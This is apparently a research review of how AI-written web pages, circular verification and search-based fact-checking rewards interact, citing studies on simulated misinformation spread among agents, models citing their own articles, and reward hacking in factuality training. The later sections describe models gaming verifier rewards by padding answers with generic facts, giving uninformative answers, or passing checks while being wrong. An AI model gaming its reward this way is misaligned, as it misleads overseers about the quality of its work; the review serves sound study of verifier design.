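Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages across the web as a whole contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest links from important sites and 11.6% on those with the most. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

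Unlike the audit's 16%, this 24% covers all languages and includes a correction for misses. That correction alone would account for most of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that AI search tools filter out some AI text.

Even studies of the same archive, Common Crawl, can disagree. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is about 33%. Both studies used the same open Pangram model, but Pew didn't correct for the model's errors. This can't explain the whole gap, because the model detects about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, so allowing for misses would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%. The two teams may also have used different thresholds or selected pages differently. Both studies may overstate the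 AI share of the full web, because some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out.

### When most of the available pages are AI-written

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how search results change as the share of AI pages grows. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining several of the original pages into a new article in the style of a website trying to rank well in search. The researchers added these pages one at a time, raising the AI share of the pool from zero to 67% (20 of 30 pages).

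In a separate test, they added pages that the model had written without the originals, with plausible but wrong names and figures. Two rankers each chose the top ten pages in each test: BM25, which matches words, and GPT-5-nano itself. The table shows the AI-written share of each top ten.

| AI share of the pool | Rewritten pages, BM25 | Rewritten pages, model ranker | Harmful pages, BM25 | Harmful pages, model ranker |
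|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | under 0.1% |

Random picks from the pool with the largest share of AI pages would be 67% AI-written, so the rise to about 80% means eight AI pages in the top ten instead of six or seven. The preference is clearer when half the pool is AI-written, because the model ranker's top ten then had between seven and eight AI pages instead of five. BM25's preference is easy to explain, since the prompt told GPT-5-nano to include distinctive words from the original pages.

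The answers hardly got worse when Yu and colleagues added AI pages. With BM25, a model that answered the questions from the top ten pages was right 68.2% of the time before any were added and 67.7% at the end. With the model ranker, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. Accuracy held up because the rewritten pages were good evidence for these questions. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. An article that combines several pages has more chances to include the right answer, and here the originals came from the top of Google's results. Yu and colleagues warn that stable accuracy can hide a loss of diversity, because a search may return eight articles that all draw on the same few originals. Counting AI-written pages doesn't measure the separate problem of how such copies can pass for independent evidence.

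The harmful pages did much worse with both rankers. BM25 returned some of them, but far fewer than random selection would have. The model ranker excluded nearly all of them. It had favoured AI text in the other test, so it can't have excluded them just because AI wrote them. It isn't clear that it excluded them for being false either. They were written without the originals, so they may have answered the questions less directly, and GPT-5-mini still judged 38.4% of them correct. With BM25, answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, though with 1,000 questions part of that drop could be chance. The answering model almost never cited a harmful page, even when BM25 had returned several.

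Some retrievers may also favour AI text for its style. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that embedding retrievers tended to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed this to AI text being more predictable, which retrievers seemed to use as a sign of relevance. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the preference in four retrievers but noted that all four had been trained on MS MARCO. Before that training, one of them, Contriever, favoured human text on both collections tested. In the paper's own test, predictability matched relevance about as often as expected by chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on examples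 that people had marked as relevant favoured AI text on every collection. Results for the other eight were mixed, and one favoured human text on 12 of the 14. Passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use slightly rarer words, as AI text does, so retrievers can learn to rank text with those features higher. The preference therefore seems to come from training rather than from embedding retrieval itself. Bing treated mostly AI-written sites nearly the same as others, which suggests that any such preference is weak in at least one commercial engine.

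### What prevalence says about errors

Suppose a share *q* of the pages a verifier reads are AI-written. Let *a* be the chance that an AI-written page wrongly supports the claim being checked, and *h* the same chance for a human-written page. The overall rate of misleading pages is then

*e* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

If *a* and *h* are equal, the AI share doesn't affect the rate of misleading pages. If *a* is 10% and *h* is 5%, an AI share of 16% raises that rate from 5% to 5.8%. If AI-written pages are more accurate than human-written ones, as the rewritten pages were in Yu and colleagues' experiment, a higher AI share lowers the rate. The audits measured *q* but not *a* or *h*, so a 16% AI share doesn't imply that a verifier has a 16% error rate, and its actual error rate can't be calculated from the audits.

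The most direct attempt to link AI text to false statements found no clear connection. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They compared the AI share with the rate of false statements month by month. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). This is evidence against a large increase in false statements, but monthly averages could miss a real difference between AI-written and human-written pages about the same obscure subject.

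A page can also mislead a verifier by leaving out facts, even if everything it states is true. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites of news articles dropped facts more often than they added new ones. If a rewrite drops the date, for example, a verifier may accept an outdated claim.

Even accurate AI-written pages can cause false support if they push counter-evidence, such as the list of Halden laureates, out of the top results. This effect would depend on which pages the search left out, so *e* wouldn't measure it, because *e* counts only misleading pages.

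An average share is also a poor guide to the evidence for any one claim. The audit's questions were about politics, health and the environment, which governments, journals and news outlets write about extensively. The share is probably higher for obscure subjects, because a verifier may find only sites that few others link to, where AI text is more common.

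## How does circular verification let a fabrication pass as supported?

Circular verification means checking a model's claim against text that comes from the same claim, or from a model's output, as if that text were independent evidence. Evidence is independent when its sources obtained the fact separately, so that an error in one wouldn't explain why the others report the same thing. An AI-written page can be good evidence if it is based on good records, but it is worthless if it is based on the claim the verifier is checking.

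### From an invention to a verdict

The loop can start with an ordinary mistake. Language models invent details without anyone intending to deceive, and *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that web search makes them more accurate but doesn't eliminate the problem. Suppose a chatbot writes a biography saying that Orvik won the 1987 Halden Prize, and the owner of a website about chemists pastes it into a new page, which a search engine indexes. Months later, another user asks a chatbot about Orvik, gets the same invented prize and runs the answer through a verifier. The verifier searches for the claim's wording, finds the page and returns "supported". The user now has a reason to publish the claim too, perhaps with a note that it passed a fact-check. If they do, the next verifier will find two pages.

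Most fabrications never get that far. If each page containing the fabrication leads on average to *R* more, and *R* is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − *R*) pages, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the number of pages can keep growing until something stops it. *R* presumably varies a lot from claim to claim, but a wrong verdict of "supported" raises it by removing a reason not to publish.

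People made the same mistake before chatbots existed. A newspaper sometimes repeats an unsourced statement from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the article as proof of the statement. In 2009, someone entered 1991 on Wikipedia as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch that came out in 1989. A BBC article repeated the wrong year in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but editors found the error hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. They restored the right year only after an American television station reported on the mix-up in 2019, which gave them another source to cite. A verifier that ranked sources by reputation would have made the same mistake as the editors.

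### How a page can depend on the claim

Dependence is strongest when the page repeats the output that the verifier is checking. The biography on the chemists' website copies the chatbot's sentence, so a match between the two shows only that someone pasted it there. The page would name the same prize and year whether or not Orvik had won.

A page can also copy another page. Suppose an amateur historian guessed on his website that Orvik had won the prize, and a genealogy site and a local blog both copied the claim. All three pages then depend on one guess. If the chatbot was trained on the historian's page, its answer may depend on that guess too. Checking the answer against any of the three pages would then show whether the chatbot had reproduced the guess, not whether Orvik had won the prize.

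Some articles in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, are close copies of Wikipedia articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia articles carrying Wikipedia's licence were on average 90% similar to the matching Wikipedia articles. A verifier that finds a statement in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one independent source for it.

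Dependence is weakest, and hardest to spot, when the page comes from a similar model with the same errors. Two models trained on much the same text might both wrongly credit a chemist of Orvik's generation with the best-known prize in her field. A page written by one would then agree with the other's answer, even though neither had copied anything and the wording might be completely different. Such a page can still provide some evidence, because the model that wrote it may have been trained on a source that the other wasn't. But its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an author with separate access to the facts.

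### What three matching pages are worth

Suppose a claim like this has a 10% chance of being true before the verifier searches, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a search finds a given author's page crediting Orvik with the prize 40% of the time if she won it and 10% of the time if she didn't. Each such page multiplies the odds by 4. Three independent pages multiply them by 64, which gives odds of 64 to 9, or a probability of 0.88.

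When pages may depend on each other, Bayes' rule needs a more careful ratio for each one:

P(page | claim true, pages already found) / P(page | claim false, pages already found).

A copy repeats the first page's claim whatever Orvik actually won, so the two chances are equal and the ratio is 1. If two of the three pages are copies of the first, the odds are 4 to 9 and the probability is 0.31.

If the first page repeats the chatbot's output, its ratio is also 1, and the probability stays at 10%. The initial 10% already accounts for the chatbot having made the claim, so using the page as evidence would count the chatbot's statement twice.

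Shared errors give a result in between. Suppose each similar model has a 20% chance of repeating the chatbot's mistake, instead of 10%, while its chance of stating the claim if it is true stays at 40%. Each page then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2, and three pages bring the probability to 0.47.

| Origin of the three pages | Pages for / against | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
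|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who learned of the prize separately | 3 / 0 | 64 | 0.88 |
| Models similar to the chatbot | 3 / 0 | 8 | 0.47 |
| One independent author and two copies | 3 / 0 | 4 | 0.31 |
| The chatbot's own output | 3 / 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A verifier that counts pages can't tell these cases apart, because the count is the same in every row. If it requires two matching pages, it accepts all four claims, and if it requires four pages, it rejects even the claim with good support. To distinguish them, it would need to know where each author got the information.

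A copy can still be useful evidence if an editor checked the claim before reprinting it. For example, if the editor reprints 80% of true claims but only 40% of false ones, a reprint doubles the odds that the claim is true. The BBC's article on the Casio would have been useful evidence if the reporter had checked the claim with Casio.

### A simulated web with 540 invented claims

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built an artificial web that agents can search and add to. They wrote 540 false claims about things that don't exist, such as that the pop group IVE added a member named Sohwa in 2024. At the start, this web held only real background pages on related subjects, none of which mentioned the invented names, so every claim began in a data void.

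Each trial has six agents. Five are honest, meaning only that they are not told what to believe, and the sixth is told to promote the claim. The promoter publishes the first article. In each of the ten rounds that follow, every agent searches for the claim's exact words, sees the titles and snippets of the top three results, reads messages from other agents and consults its own notes. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain. The promoter publishes another article in every round it is active, and an honest agent publishes one whenever it accepts the claim. Other agents can find the new articles in the next round.

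When Yu and colleagues asked the models about the claims directly, with no search or discussion, the models accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted when every agent could message every other. In the third column, the promoter ran on the same model as the honest agents. In the last column, it always ran on the small model Qwen3-8B, in a test with 100 of the claims.

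| Honest agents' model | Asked directly | Promoter on the same model | Promoter on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 10.0 |
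| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 17.6 |

The figures for direct questions are low partly because Yu and colleagues had removed candidate claims that another small Qwen model accepted without evidence. Even so, the figures show that a model's caution about a bare claim is a poor guide to what it will do once it can search. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters accepted more claims than the one with 8 billion.

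Some of this acceptance is understandable, because the agents could find nothing that contradicted the claims. That doesn't excuse accepting claims that can't be true, such as that a 2024 paper had identified the largest prime number. One Gemini agent rejected that claim because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. But on average the four Qwen models accepted 82.4% of the impossible claims, compared with 97.8% of the most plausible ones.

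In one trial, an agent made the counting mistake in the table of probabilities. The claim was that Amazon has an internal division called Project Bindweed for research on drone deliveries. In the first round, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent found the promoter's article and two real pages about Amazon, noticed that only one source mentioned the project, and answered "uncertain". In the second round, it found two articles about Project Bindweed whose snippets began with the same sentence. It said that "two independent sources" now confirmed the project and accepted the claim. It then published its own article, which cited the growing evidence as a reason to believe the claim.

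A GPT-5.5 agent behaved similarly with an invented Xiaomi wristband. It first objected that it had no independent evidence. By the next round, all three of its search results were articles by other agents and the promoter, and it accepted the claim.

### How the claims spread

Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to test each way of spreading a claim separately. With web search alone, agents accepted 85.0% of the claims, about the same as with everything switched on (84.4%). With conversation alone, they accepted 27.5%, so claims can spread between agents without search. With memory alone, they accepted 6.6%, barely more than the 4.1% the model accepted when asked directly, because an agent's notes can preserve a claim but can't add new evidence for it. Embedding search, whether alone or combined with BM25, gave nearly the same results as BM25 alone.

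Claims spread almost as widely when the agents who accepted them did not publish more articles. Acceptance was 84.4% when honest agents published after accepting a claim, 80.4% when they could also publish articles expressing doubt or disagreement, and 83.1% when they never published. However, the promoter kept publishing in all three versions, so the agents always had false articles to find.

A further test shows why the extra copies mattered so little. Yu and colleagues gave the model ten search results, with no discussion or earlier rounds, and varied how many came from the promoter. The model accepted 88.1% of the claims when one result was false and at least 98.0% when five or more were. All the false articles came from the promoter, so the additional ones should have added no support, yet the share of claims the model did not accept fell from about 12% to 2% or less. Each false article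 also replaced a background page, but those pages had no information about the invented thing, so losing them probably explains little of the change. The model did overcount copies, but one false article was enough for it to accept most claims. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in deep research agents, where one false document accounted for most of the harm.

Copies might matter more for how long a falsehood lasts. In another test, the promoter fell silent at round 5, but its articles stayed online and the agents kept their notes. By round 10, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 points at any level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A promoter that carried on would have raised it by at most another 2.6 points. Silencing a source therefore achieves little while its pages remain online. But the test didn't remove the promoter's articles and leave only the copies,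 so it doesn't show whether copies alone could sustain acceptance.

The false beliefs also affected later answers. After the discussions, Yu and colleagues asked agents for three recommendations, such as which members of IVE to follow, on 260 of the subjects. Claude Opus 5 included the nonexistent item in 15.3% of its answers, and Qwen3-32B did so in 75.8%. Letting the agents search again with the new question lowered these rates only slightly, to 13.1% and 72.6%.

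### Reminders, labels and corrections

Yu and colleagues tested four remedies with Qwen3-8B, starting from an acceptance rate of 84.4%. In all four tests, the promoter stopped contributing at round 5.

| Remedy | When it began | Claims accepted | Claims accepted by all five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | From the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
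| "Official source" label on background pages | From the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation article | After round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | After round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels were meant to make the agents take the background pages seriously, but they had little chance of working because those pages didn't mention the invented thing and so couldn't contradict the claim. In the Orvik example, this would be like labeling a reliable history of chemistry "official" when it doesn't discuss the Halden Prize.

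A different model wrote one refutation article per claim, arguing that the posts supporting the claim gave no adequate reason to believe it. Professional fact-checkers used much the same approach, showing that the source was inadequate, to refute most of the claims that Glockner and colleagues examined. By the end of round 5, the promoter could have published five articles and the honest agents up to 25, but the search results had room for only three articles, including the refutation if it appeared. Some agents may therefore never have seen it.

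The broadcast bypassed the search engine by sending every honest agent a notice that the claim had been reviewed and found false. This was by far the most effective remedy, but it needs somebody who already knows the truth, and the agents had to take the notice on trust. All 540 claims were false, so the experiment can't show whether a mistaken notice would make agents reject a true claim just as readily. It also can't show whether the reminder reduced false support partly by making the model more reluctant to accept any claim.

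### Models that cite their own articles

A verifier often uses a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the claim. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested what happens when a model's search results include articles based on its own earlier answers. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They gave a model a question and at least five web pages and collected ten answers. The model then expanded one answer into an article, which replaced one of the original pages, and the process repeated. In a more realistic version, the new articles joined a pool with the original pages, and a search selected the ten most relevant passages each time.

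Druck and Smith counted the answers to a question about the best products, places or people as collapsed when all ten named the same ones. For requests for advice, the answers in every pair they compared had to be paraphrases of each other. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended in collapse. The rate was 74% to 83% in the tests with a searchable pool. Answers didn't collapse in a control test without the model's own articles.

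One question was who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. GPT-5.2's ten answers named a variety of streamers at first, but by the fifth round they all named the same people. One streamer went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while another who had often appeared at the start was no longer named. Nine separate runs ended with nine different selections. The agreement within each run was largely due to chance, because it depended on which answers happened to become articles early on. A verifier that read the final articles could easily mistake this agreement for a consensus.

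Models cited their own articles far more often than other pages. In the round after the first replacement, the citation rate was 38.9% for the model's own article, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-written and 7.4% for the rest. The model's articles were also more direct and better organised, which explains part of the gap. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rate was still 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for other pages. After adjusting for eight measures of quality, Druck and Smith estimate that a page's citation rate was 26 percentage points higher if the model had written it, and that AI authorship in itself did not raise the rate.

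Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own work, but they can't tell whether the style or the content causes this. An article based on a model's answer contains what the model was already likely to say. If a judge has the same preference, it will give the most weight to pages that repeat its own output, even though those pages should count least.

The results from the simulated web only partly fit this idea. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents accepted fewer claims when the promoter ran on Qwen3-8B than when it ran on their own model. However, both Llama models accepted more claims from the Qwen promoter than from a Llama one. A simpler explanation for the Llama results is that some models write more convincing articles than others. The samples of claims also differed, so neither explanation is certain.

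*RAG Collapse* is only indirect evidence about false support, because it measures a loss of variety rather than a rise in false statements. It leaves out questions with one correct answer, such as who won a prize, because ten identical answers may all be correct. A model that scored the pages for quality also rated the self-written articles as accurate as the originals. The simulations show what happens once a model retrieves its own articles, but they don't measure how often this happens on the real web. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the search-marketing agency, which has a commercial interest in how AI tools choose their sources.

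### Documented cases

The most complete real example is from 2023. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, the information scientist Daniel Griffin posted two chatbots' false statements about Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computer science, on his blog. He presented them as examples of misinformation and added a disclaimer. Despite the disclaimer, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard later repeated the statements as if they were true. But the article doesn't mention any further copies, and nobody had asked Bing or Bard to check the statements. Both were early search chatbots, and current ones might handle the disclaimer better.

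Grokipedia could produce the same kind of loop on a much larger scale. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes how Grok, xAI's language model, writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the article about himself. Seven of them seemed to be Grok's fabrications, including an award from Manhattan College. A second article combined his career with that of a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles were labelled "fact-checked by Grok", the same model that wrote them. Adair could spot the errors easily, but a verifier looking up the award might find only the Grokipedia article.

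Errors on Grokipedia can last a long time. In August 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *称要超越维基百科，马斯克的 AI 百科 Grokipedia 已三个多月无更新* on an investigation by Lawfare, an American publication. Lawfare looked at 34,519 Grokipedia pages where readers had suggested corrections. Over three months, Grokipedia hadn't marked any of the 225,496 suggestions as accepted or rejected. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. An error copied from Wikipedia could therefore have survived on Grokipedia for months after Wikipedia's editors had fixed it.

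Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but it is unclear how often. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that Ahrefs, a marketing-data company, found it in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%. English Wikipedia received around 2.9 million citations in the same sample. Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's citations at 0.01% to 0.02%. One response can contain many citations, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference, so the two firms probably used different kinds of prompts. Chatbots mostly cited Grokipedia for niche or very specific facts, which many atomic claims are also about.

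In at least one case, a chatbot citing Grokipedia repeated a falsehood. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* describes tests by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited the site nine times across more than a dozen questions. ChatGPT didn't cite it when prompted to repeat well-known misinformation, such as claims about the January 6 insurrection. But it repeated already debunked claims about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. This shows that a false claim can pass from an AI-written page into a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't show that Grok invented the claim.

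People can also supply the original falsehood. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta recalls that Grokipedia's first article about her accused her Stanford team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The team hadn't done so. She traces the claim to one commentator, and a writer later included it in written testimony to Congress. A verifier that found it in both an encyclopedia and the Congressional record might conclude that two very different sources agreed, although both statements originated with the same person.

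None of these cases shows the whole loop. Thomas Germain invented a hot-dog ranking to test AI search tools, and other pages repeated it after chatbots had accepted it. This resembles part of the loop, but the fabrication came from a person rather than an AI.

| Case | Who invented the claim? | Did a chatbot repeat it as true? | Did other pages copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon | Chatbots | Yes | Not reported |
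| Adair's award | Apparently Grok | Not reported | Not reported |
| Richard Evans | Not established | Yes | Not reported |
| DiResta's team | A person | Not reported | Yes, including Grokipedia |
| Hot-dog ranking | A person | Yes | Yes |

The chatbots in these cases were answering questions, not judging claims. The Project Bindweed trial is closer to what a verifier does, but it used an artificial web.

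Real loops may well be more common than this short list suggests, because they are hard to notice from outside. Griffin recognised the statements about Shannon because he had posted them himself, and Adair and DiResta were reading about their own lives. An invented prize for an obscure chemist has no reader with that first-hand knowledge, and once several websites have copied it, even a careful researcher may be unable to tell which page came first.

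## What happens when a model is trained to please such a verifier?

A false claim that gets past a verifier normally misleads only the people who rely on that verdict. If the verdict is also used as a training reward, it makes the model more likely to write similar claims.

The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model's writing shifts towards whatever scores well. This shift doesn't require any knowledge of how the verifier works or any intent to fool it. If answers with an invented prize score better than answers that leave it out, invented prizes become more common.

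A verifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail as a reward. Researchers measure its accuracy on ordinary answers, where the claims it wrongly accepts may be rare. Training a model to please the verifier can make those claims common, so the measured accuracy no longer applies. The reward may then rise while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls, which is called reward hacking.

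### A higher reward for fewer true claims

Suppose a model that writes biographies of chemists can choose between two topics, and its reward is the share of its claims that the verifier accepts. Topic A is the chemists' research. The model gets 70% of these claims right. The verifier accepts only 50% of the true ones, because much of the evidence is in journals that its search can't read, and 5% of the false ones. Topic B is minor awards. The model gets only 30% of these claims right, but the web has many unsigned profiles and promotional pages about awards, so the verifier accepts 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The average reward per claim is

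Topic A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365

Topic B: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66

The table shows what happens as the model moves from research to awards.

| Share of claims about awards | Reward per claim | Claims that are true | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.66 | 30% | 36% |

Someone who audited the verifier before training would find that 95% of the claims it accepted were true. By the end of training, the figure would be 36%, although the verifier hadn't changed.

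These numbers are invented, so they show only that such a shift is possible. The shift also depends on how much choice the prompt gives the model. Each update compares answers to the same prompt, so awards being an easy topic helps the model only if the prompt lets it write about awards instead of something else. "Tell me about Lena Orvik" leaves that choice open, but "What did Lena Orvik discover?" mostly doesn't.

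Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for this kind of failure. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share that is both accepted and right is *p*(1 − *q*). At any point in training, this share falls while the reward rises if

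*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*) > 0.

In the example, the share of claims the verifier accepts (*p*) rises from 36.5% to 66%, but the share of accepted claims that are false (*q*) rises from 4% to 64%. As a result, claims that are both accepted and true fall from 35% of all claims to 24%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record, because a run in which every accepted answer is right can produce exactly the same prompts, answers and rewards as a run in which many are wrong. A rising reward curve is therefore no evidence that the answers are improving, and more data from the same verifier doesn't help.

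The researchers showed this with a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The flaw was easy to find because about 30% of the examples the model had first learned from already exploited it. When the researchers also checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct.

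### Two rewards for factual answers

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a reward built on VeriScore, which searches Google for each claim. A team from Meta and the University of Washington used it to train the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Any other answer scores

*R* = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μJ*,

where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims. *J* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the one the untrained model gives, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, the second is a bonus for detail, and the third should keep answers relevant. For the main model, the team set *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1, so there was no separate bonus for detail. The first term still slightly favours longer answers. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is supported, while an answer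 with 50 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.98.

Because of the first term, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of acceptance is above the answer's current *S*/(*T* + 1). Whether the claim is true matters only if it changes that chance. In the two-topic example, if an answer currently scores 0.55, adding a false claim about an award would raise the expected score because the verifier accepts 60% of such claims, while adding a true claim about research would lower it because the verifier accepts only 50% of those.

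*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving partial credit invites reward hacking. The paper's reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier reads the whole answer at once, without splitting it into atomic claims. Its instructions explicitly give the point to an answer that includes information missing from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it.

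The verifier therefore accepts a fabrication that nobody has contradicted. Suppose it accepts all nine true claims in a biography of Orvik, and the model can either add or leave out the false claim that she won the Halden Prize. The table omits the small relevance term.

| The prize claim | *S*/(*T* + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves it out | 0.900 | 1 |
| A page repeats it and none contradicts it | 0.909 | 1 |
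| No page mentions it | 0.818 | 1 |
| The list of laureates contradicts it | 0.818 | 0 |

The precision-based reward credits the model for an invented claim if a weak source supports it, and penalises the model if the search finds nothing. The binary reward never gives the model more for including the claim than for leaving it out, but it penalises the model only if the search finds counter-evidence. That condition is hard to meet, because fact-checkers had no direct counter-evidence for most of the false claims that Glockner and colleagues examined, and in a data void there is none.

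The binary reward still removed most of the false claims. After training with it, the open model Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. On average over two sets of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with a VeriScore reward. The evaluation used a different judge and required evidence for each claim, so the model hadn't simply learned to avoid contradictions.

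All-or-nothing scoring probably explains this, because any additional claim could contradict a document and lose the whole reward. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of doing so, an answer with 30 claims would earn the reward 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49% of the time. A model that can't tell which of its doubtful claims will be contradicted does best to drop them all. The danger is that it learns to keep the doubtful claims that the documents won't contradict.

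The training data also excluded prompts for which the reward was likely to be least reliable. Chen and colleagues collected the documents in advance and discarded any prompt with fewer than three, because so few are often not enough to check an answer. Prompts about obscure subjects were the most likely to be discarded. The researchers also searched for documents using a reference answer from the dataset rather than the trained model's claims. This avoided a query echo of the model's inventions, but the reference answers came from OpenAI chatbots, so the search may have favoured pages that agreed with those answers.

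### What models did to raise the reward

Most of the reward hacking these teams observed made answers less useful rather than less true. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law, and the answer got a high score.

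The team then trained the model with different versions of the reward. The table shows results averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
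| Precision and a small detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with general facts. Someone who looked only at the verifier's scores would have chosen that version. Adding the relevance term solved most of the problem, but a larger detail bonus brought it back.

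Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour. Training Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while their binary reward left it at 53.9. But when they reduced the penalty for drifting from the original model, the model trained with the binary reward earned the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. In a variant that rewarded the percentage of claims without a contradiction, the model wrote true but less relevant statements.

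Padding with obvious facts is probably the easiest way to raise this kind of reward. The verifier will almost always accept that immigration lawyers advise on visas, and the model can write this without learning which errors the verifier misses. Adding a relevance term reduces the reward for padding, but the next-best option could then be a relevant claim that the verifier accepts too easily, which is more harmful. The researchers didn't test for this in any of these experiments, because they judged accuracy automatically against retrieved text.

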